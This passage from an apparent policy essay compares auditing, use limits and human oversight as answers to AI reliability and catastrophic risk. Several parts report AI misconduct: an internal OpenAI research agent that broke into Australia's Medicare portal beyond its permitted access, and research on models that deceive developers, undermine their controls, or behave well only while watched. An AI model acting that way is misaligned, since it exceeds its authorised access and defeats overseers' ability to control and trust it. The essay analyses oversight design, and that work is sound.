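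The dangerous-capability question is harder to test, especially in biology, where the real task is too dangerous to attempt. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a stand-in virus that isn't known to cause disease. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and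 the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

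Much of this supports the skeptic's view. These models did very well on written biology tests but made little difference in the laboratory. Participants also overestimated AI. Over the eight weeks, those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less impressed.

The trial is weak evidence about the worst case, though. It measured what typical beginners got from AI after four hours of training, and 40 percent of them never showed a model a picture of their work. The researchers had expected roughly 19 percent of participants to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They warn against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. The models are also old. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended,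 and AI has improved greatly since. The trial supports the claim that the AI of mid-2025 didn't give most beginners the skills of a virologist, but a government would be reckless to use it as proof that the models of December 2026 are safe to release.

### What every auditor needs

Both kinds of auditor need to see the relevant evidence, be independent of the company, and be free to publish. New York's bias auditors couldn't assess discrimination properly when employers didn't have the data. Similarly, someone who tests only the public version of a model can't know what its developer is running internally.

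The most ambitious attempts to solve this problem are voluntary. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", an arrangement explained in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, they did the work of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

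In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a large speedup from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace of research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR also read a private version, which put the central estimate just below two and added that the real figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which nobody could have worked out from the public version alone.

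METR had less freedom to publish. Anthropic said it had redacted so much of METR's evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a respectable reason, particularly to anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. METR could still disclose that redactions had affected its findings and freely state its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust. Redactions can be lighter. In an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the exceptions identified in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

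OpenAI's program is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such programs and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI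 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for starting the program voluntarily but says the program falls short of Altman's pledge.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether they get more access, and can request redactions. Transluce will publish which of its requests OpenAI declined, and will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal. If Transluce found similar behavior in such a model, it could warn the committee but couldn't publish the finding.

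These programs offer little to a capability skeptic. OpenAI's assessors study alignment, safeguards and monitoring, rather than whether ChatGPT recognizes a heart attack. But the arrangement would work equally well for reliability auditors, who could compare a company's private records of its product's errors with its advertising, just as METR compared Anthropic's private estimate with the public one.

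### What the law requires, and when companies must report

A company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is not a law, and neither of the two main state laws on frontier AI requires outside audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can lawfully report that none did. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and legislators later amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect on January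 1, 2027. Neither law requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

The laws do more to require incident reporting. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours. OpenAI took far longer than this to tell the Australian agency about the Medicare breach.

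But the deadlines apply to very few events. California's definition mostly covers incidents in which people are killed or injured because of stolen model weights, a loss of control over a model, or a catastrophic risk that materializes. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it probably would not have qualified. Nor would a case in which a chatbot told someone having a heart attack to stay at home, even if that person died, because the law concerns catastrophes.

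Both worries are good reasons to include near misses like the Medicare breach. Companies might then send regulators too many trivial reports. A government could reduce that problem by asking for a short periodic summary of minor incidents and keeping the urgent deadlines for serious ones.

Regulators will also miss incidents if the people who know about them are afraid to speak. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. These provisions don't help an engineer who thinks a medical chatbot is worse than the company advertises, and they don't protect outside researchers. A company can close a researcher's account for probing its chatbot, whether the researcher was looking for bad medical advice or for help with a weapon. A legal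 safe harbor for good-faith testing would therefore address both worries.

### False reassurance and scarce auditors

A bad audit can be worse than none, because people may trust it more than it deserves. Gerchick and colleagues describe a hiring tool whose audit used only test data, with the results shown entirely in green on a dashboard. They cite the term "audit washing" for the danger that a weak audit will make a harmful product look respectable.

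*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) makes a similar complaint about frontier AI. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that they are too close socially to employees of AI companies, and that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. METR says that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. Its conduct is a better defense. It publicly doubted whether Anthropic's models were still below the company's own warning threshold, which a compliant auditor probably wouldn't have done. But Gyges is right about METR's authority, because METR can warn people about a model but can't stop Anthropic from using it.

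The other difficulty is a shortage of good auditors. Gerchick and colleagues could identify only 11 organizations behind the New York audits, and METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators who are testing models for signs of rebellion can't test medical chatbots at the same time. Funding may ease the shortage in catastrophic risk auditing, as METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but that money won't pay to train people to audit hiring software.

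The two kinds of audit compete less than they seem to, because they need different people. A hiring audit calls for statisticians and employment lawyers, while a test for help with weapons calls for virologists and security experts. Auditors can also share some of the work. If they run a model many times on the same tasks and publish every result, a hospital can see how often it fails and a security agency can see whether it ever succeeds. But they still need some separate tests, since a hospital needs results from ordinary use and a security agency needs results from testers who try hard to draw out what the model can do. It therefore makes sense to send the few specialists in dangerous capabilities to the handful of companies that build frontier models, and to leave most reliability audits to the agencies that already regulate medicine, employment and other fields where people use AI.

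## Where should AI not be used, and for how long?

Even after a perfect audit, a government must still decide what people may do with an AI system. For example, a state might set a use limit that lets a hospital's AI agent suggest drugs but not prescribe them. Someone worried about people trusting AI too much and someone worried about catastrophe might both support that rule, but they would disagree about when to repeal it.

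A limit imposed because a system makes too many mistakes should lapse once tests show that the system no longer does, since the limit would then only keep people from a tool that works. But if the limit is there because of the harm the system could do if misused or out of anyone's control, better performance is no reason to lift it and may be a reason to tighten it.

Greater reliability can also increase the danger, because people give more reliable systems tasks where errors do more harm. Suppose a company's AI agent makes a serious error on one task in a hundred. The company lets it handle only small payments, so an error costs about $1,000 and the expected loss is about $10 per task. A better agent makes a serious error on one task in a thousand. If the company then gives it access to accounts where an error costs $100,000, the expected loss rises to $100 per task.

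Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring that organizations don't give AI consequential decisions until it has done well on lesser ones. This practice is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it is also how a very capable system would come to hold power, including one that behaved well only while people were checking. The company in the example could have kept the payments small, and a use limit can require such restraint.

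### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In the fall of 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

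In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. His main objection to autonomous weapons was therefore one he hoped research would resolve.

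Amodei objected to surveillance for a different reason. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he feared that powerful AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. An unreliable model would do this badly, which might get innocent people into trouble, but a reliable one would make the surveillance he feared possible. Better models should therefore strengthen the case for the surveillance limit, even as they weaken the case for the other limit in the same contract.

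If a future Claude could tell soldiers from civilians better than trained infantry can, most of the case against using it in weapons would disappear. Amodei also wrote that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons can't exercise the judgment of professional troops, and that they need guardrails that don't yet exist. Judgment is partly a matter of reliability, since testers could check how a weapon responds to a surrendering enemy.

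Guardrails meant to restrain the people who give the orders would still be needed if weapons became reliable. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd of protesters, but weapons that reliably obeyed would not, so greater reliability would increase the power of whoever commanded them. Amodei had raised this kind of fear in January, in an essay that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A limit based on that fear should last until the law effectively controls who can command such weapons and for what purpose. Some opponents of autonomous weapons go further, holding that a machine should never decide to kill anyone, and no test result could refute that position.

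So part of the refusal could survive, but only on a different argument from the one Amodei emphasized. Anthropic has not been clear about which argument matters more. In January, Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how "these particular models behave". In its lawsuit, the company said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A better model would undermine the first reason but not the second. Anthropic's position would be easier to assess if the company said what evidence would end its objection to autonomous weapons.

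### The government's case, and the courts

The Pentagon denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. But it rejected a supplier's right to decide which uses were allowed. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

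The government has a strong argument here. Voters can remove a government that misuses weapons, but not Anthropic's management, and commanders don't want to have to consult a software company during a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

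But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit on the uses that worried Anthropic. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, but he said only that the Pentagon did not *want* fully autonomous weapons, and a later secretary might want them. Amodei's example of purchased records shows that some large-scale surveillance may already be legal.

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The formal designations followed in March under two laws.

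In his memo justifying them, Michael described AI models as vulnerable to manipulation and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Both sides were therefore arguing that Claude was unreliable. Anthropic thought it was too unpredictable to choose whom to kill, while the government thought that Claude with Anthropic's restrictions was too unpredictable for soldiers to depend on. Judges took up the point at a hearing in May, where Judge Gregory Katsas said, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

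On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence also undercut the fear of sabotage. Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military is running it, and it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which is only a contractual promise. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

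On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Katsas, writing for the majority, read a 2018 procurement law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever their motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that Congress had meant to stop sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had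 been open about its restrictions.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The case was still open in November.

Neither ruling settles whether an AI model is fit to control a weapon. Lin also accepted that the department may buy from whichever AI company it likes, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the military from using a rival's model for the same purpose. A lasting limit on autonomous weapons would have to come from Congress or an international agreement. If the appeals court's ruling stands, AI companies will have a reason to leave limits out of their military contracts. Capability skeptics should dislike that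 too, since a model's maker often knows best where the model fails.

### A ban in Illinois and a trial in Utah

In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

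The law's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. That is a worry about reliability, yet the law has no expiry date and no test that a chatbot could pass to qualify. An unqualified person can study and get a license to practice therapy, but therapy from a chatbot would stay illegal until the legislature changed the law, even if the chatbot did better than licensed therapists in careful trials.

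A permanent ban might also be justified because a chatbot that was very good at changing how people think, and that talked with millions of them about their private lives, would give its owner a worrying amount of influence. If that is the reason for the ban, the law is too narrow, because a companion app could have the same influence without offering therapy.

Utah has tried the opposite approach. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments under such an arrangement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the trial to twelve months and forbids the company from implying that the state endorses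 its technology.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, for the first 100 patients, physicians check each of the AI's recommendations before it goes to a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500, they check after the AI has issued the prescription, and then the checks become less rigorous. The company says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and it sends the state monthly reports.

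These numbers are small. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent, by the same reasoning as for the 300 clean trials of an audited product. After 600 such patients, it could still be about 0.5 percent, which seems tolerable for acne creams but would be alarming for heart drugs.

Patient numbers also measure only how long a system has been running. Another Utah pilot, in which a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions, sets a performance standard as well. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98 percent of the first 250 cases, which they review before the prescription goes out, and in more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The company moves to monthly samples only after meeting both thresholds.

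An AI that agreed with physicians only 97 percent of the time would have about a 13 percent chance of passing the first stage by luck. It would almost certainly fail the second, but by then its mistakes would already have reached patients. Stages like these are a sensible way to end a limit based on unreliability if companies return to an earlier stage when they replace the model, since Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models aren't always more consistent.

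Utah's doctors are divided about the program. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot run by Doctronic, another company whose AI renews prescriptions. The board had learned of the pilot only after it began. It argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because a patient's condition, doses and other drugs may have changed. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the reported incidents have been rated as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients, based on comparisons with the supervising clinicians' decisions. That is encouraging, but a patient who stays on an outdated drug for a year might never be reported as an incident.

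Nolla's pilot also restricts the AI to creams and other topical treatments, and this limit doesn't loosen as the patient count rises. The company's clinicians handle everything else. The limit matters more than the checks because it caps the harm any error can do. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical advisor, would like to include patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. Success with acne would be poor evidence for either, so each extension should start again with full review.

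Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law, published on November 24, that would set general rules for medical AI and sort systems by their autonomy. An assistive system makes suggestions to a licensed provider, who decides. A directive system can act before a provider reviews its work, but it must follow an approved protocol. An "integrated autonomous" system can diagnose and treat patients with no real check by a provider. These categories would let the state loosen one kind of limit while keeping the others.

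### Europe's separate tracks

The European Union's AI Act largely addresses the two concerns separately. One set of rules applies to AI that the Act classifies as high-risk because of how it is used, for example in hiring, credit decisions, policing or regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, meet standards of accuracy and robustness, and allow for human oversight under Article 14.

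The other track depends on the model and covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. So if a company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, the tool's provider must show that the tool works well enough for hiring, and the model's developer must look for dangers unrelated to hiring.

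The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, changed the timetable. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the dates for high-risk systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes the new bans.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
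| August 2, 2026 | The Act's general start date, and the European Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone uses such as hiring and education |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices |

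The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and those for products a year later. According to the law firm Cobalt, lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards, the systems for checking compliance and the Commission's guidelines were unfinished. Europe already regulates the most capable models for systemic risk, but because of the delay, many of the rules that would most interest a capability skeptic are still a year or more away. The delay also shows how hard it is to write a limit that depends on performance, since people first have to agree on how to measure it.

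The Act allows the Commission to remove a use from the list of stand-alone high-risk uses if it no longer poses a significant risk. The bans are harder to undo, and at least one rests on both kinds of reason. The Act forbids most software that infers employees' or students' emotions. Its preamble cites the software's limited reliability and the imbalance of power at work and in education. If the software became accurate, the first reason would disappear, but the second would become stronger, because an employer who could read workers' feelings would have more power over them.

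The Act has little to offer on the Anthropic dispute. It exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) proposes a limit on autonomy that would apply in every field. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four researchers who answered the pause letter, wrote it with Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, all then at Hugging Face.

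Mitchell and her co-authors treat autonomy as a scale. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third it picks tools, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without human constraints. Each step up transfers some control from people to the system. Since models make mistakes that nobody can fully predict, each step gives those mistakes more ways to cause harm, for example by exposing private data or setting off a chain of further errors. The paper concludes that developers should not build systems at the highest level and should keep people able to intervene.

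They support this with a 1980 false alarm, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews prepared to take off before people checked the report against other warning systems and found the mistake. A fully autonomous system might have launched a counterattack.

The best reply is that this scale measures how freely a system can act, when what matters is how much harm it can do. An agent sealed inside a test computer can write and run any code without harming anyone, while a system that can only press one button could start a nuclear war. It would make more sense to limit what a system can affect, especially when the effects can't be reversed. Human supervisors also make mistakes, and in some jobs a machine will be both faster and more accurate than the person supervising it. A car's automatic emergency brake, for example, would be useless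 if it waited for the driver's approval.

This reply is right about the scale, but it depends on developers knowing what their agents can affect. OpenAI did not intend to give its research agent access to Medicare's server, but the agent found its own way in, which becomes possible when a system can write and run new code. A list of forbidden actions would probably not have covered this. A safer rule would block access to everything outside the test computer unless someone had approved it, which is close to what Mitchell and her co-authors want.

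Their argument also gives two reasons for restricting AI, and one may expire while the other still holds. As agents make fewer mistakes, the case for checking routine and reversible work gets weaker. A developer could reasonably let a well-tested agent reorganize its files unsupervised. The case against giving an agent sole control of missiles or a power grid depends much less on its average error rate, and the *AI 2027* team agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI should not control such critical systems. Even if an agent earned some trust by running a grid flawlessly for a year, its owner should still keep a way to take back control.

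## Does keeping a human in charge answer both worries?

Laws that call for human oversight often don't distinguish between two jobs. One is correcting individual errors, as when a radiologist rejects an AI's reading of a scan. The other is keeping the power to stop or redirect the system, as when a hospital stops using the software. A person who can take back control of a power grid from an AI isn't necessarily checking what the AI does with it.

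A capability skeptic expects the system to make mistakes and mainly wants a human to catch them before they reach a patient. Someone who fears catastrophe mainly wants a human to be able to shut the system down, because a very capable system might do something far worse than misread a scan. A person who can do one of these jobs may be unable to do the other. A radiologist who corrects the software's readings may have no authority to switch it off, and the engineer who can switch it off may not know how to read a scan.

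### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses both jobs, though it covers the first in much more detail. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

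One item on the list helps with the second job. Overseers must be able to use a stop button, or something similar, to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". This is easy for a chatbot, but an AI that balances a power grid can't just stop. Its designers have to work out beforehand who or what will run the grid without it.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Suppose each checker misses half of the false matches and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the true ones. If they judge independently, a quarter of the false matches get past both of them, but they reject almost 10 percent of the true ones. This is worthwhile if arresting the wrong person is worse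 than missing a suspect. However, two people looking at the same misleading photograph don't judge independently, so the second checker will usually catch fewer false matches than this.

Article 14 does little for someone who fears catastrophe, because it covers only the Act's high-risk systems. It requires a stop button for a hiring tool, but generally not for an agent doing research inside an AI company, such as the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

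### When does a reviewer improve accuracy?

Suppose an AI system gives the wrong answer in a share *e* of cases, and a person reviews every answer. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers, but also overturns a share *f* of the right ones. Review adds *ec* to the share of right answers and takes away (1 − *e*)*f*, so the change in accuracy is:

gain = ec − (1 − e)f

Take an AI that is wrong 20 percent of the time, and a reviewer who catches half of its errors and wrongly overturns 5 percent of its correct answers:

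0.20 × 0.50 − 0.80 × 0.05 = +0.06

Review raises accuracy by 6 percentage points. In 10,000 cases the reviewer fixes 1,000 answers and spoils 400.

Now take a better AI that is wrong only 2 percent of the time. Its remaining errors are probably subtler, and a reviewer who has just seen hundreds of correct answers is probably paying less attention, so suppose that the reviewer catches 30 percent of them:

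0.02 × 0.30 − 0.98 × 0.05 = −0.043

This time review lowers accuracy by 4.3 points, because the reviewer fixes 60 wrong answers and changes 490 correct ones to wrong ones. This happens even though the reviewer is equally good throughout the table, always catching half of the errors and overturning 5 percent of the correct answers.

| AI's error rate | Wrong answers fixed per 10,000 cases | Right answers spoiled per 10,000 cases | Change in accuracy |
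|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 400 | +6.0 points |
| 10% | 500 | 450 | +0.5 points |
| 5% | 250 | 475 | −2.3 points |
| 2% | 100 | 490 | −3.9 points |

For this reviewer, the break-even point is an error rate of about 9 percent. In general, review helps only if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, a reviewer must be more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, and if it is wrong 2 percent of the time, more than 49 times as likely.

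A law that requires a person to approve every output can protect people at first but harm them later because the AI has improved. A skeptic whose only concern is accuracy should therefore want such a law to expire, and Utah's staged checks on AI prescriptions are one way to arrange that.

### What people do when the AI is wrong

Researchers have tested how many errors reviewers catch, often with radiologists as subjects. In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

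When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were right only 19.8 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8 percent, and the very experienced 45.5 percent.

These results can be put roughly into the formula, with an error rate of 30 percent. The very experienced radiologists caught about 46 percent of the wrong suggestions and overturned about 18 percent of the right ones, so they would have improved on the supposed AI's accuracy by about one percentage point. The inexperienced radiologists would have lowered it by about eight points.

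The study compared mammograms with correct suggestions to different mammograms with wrong ones, so harder cases could explain some of the drop. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* avoids that problem because its nine readers rated the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion 63.3 percent of the time without the AI and 23.3 percent with it. The very experienced readers didn't change at all. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

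An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers found 71 percent of cancers, but only 39 percent when the AI had missed them. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that people sometimes never look at the evidence that the AI is wrong, rather than seeing it and deferring to the AI anyway.

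Experience seems to protect people better than warnings do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, includes a trial in which physicians who had been taught about AI's weaknesses still followed its bad advice. That result is discouraging for a law that relies on overseers remaining aware of automation bias.

The same review reports much better results for detection. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. In a trial of colonoscopies, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. These conditions are favorable for a human reviewer because the AI marks a spot that the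 doctor can examine and judge.

An open-ended diagnosis is harder to check at a glance. Sánchez found one randomized trial of this kind of diagnosis, in which physicians scored 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the doctors' difficulty in using a better diagnostician than themselves is probably less outdated.

A newer simulation found a larger benefit. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three 74.6 percent of the time with AI and 62.3 percent without it. But when the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8 percent of the time if they could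 see it and 38.8 percent if they couldn't, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favors the AI, because doctors without it had no reference works either. At least one author is affiliated with the tool's maker.

### When the machine is better than its supervisor

These medical results fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

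On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, although they did better than people alone by 0.64. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own.

Two tasks from one research team illustrate this. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 percent of the time and people 81 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73 percent but people scored 55 percent, and together they reached 69 percent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference on average.

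The experiments varied widely, and most used laboratory tasks and AI systems that are now obsolete, so the exact averages are out of date. But if supervision works best when the supervisor is more capable than the AI, progress in AI since 2023 has made the finding more worrying.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues looked for better ways to combine human and AI answers. They used 1,886 questions, more than 420 people recruited online, and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. Choosing between the human and AI answers according to their confidence gave 69.3 percent accuracy, barely above the AI's 68.9 percent alone.

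The people had little to add, since they were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions. Those questions were also hard to find, because the AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong.

The researchers then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI's 37.7 percent. They improved mostly by adopting the AI's correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

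Some of the questions asked people to detect deception, which is closer to what someone worried about loss of control would need from an overseer. In one of the three sets, the majority answer from people scored 83.3 percent and the AI scored 81.7. In another, people scored 42.2 percent and the AI scored 57.8. Splitting a question into smaller parts helped people with long documents and factual research but did not help them detect deception. Trained investigators might do better than people recruited online, but they would also face much stronger models than GPT-5-mini.

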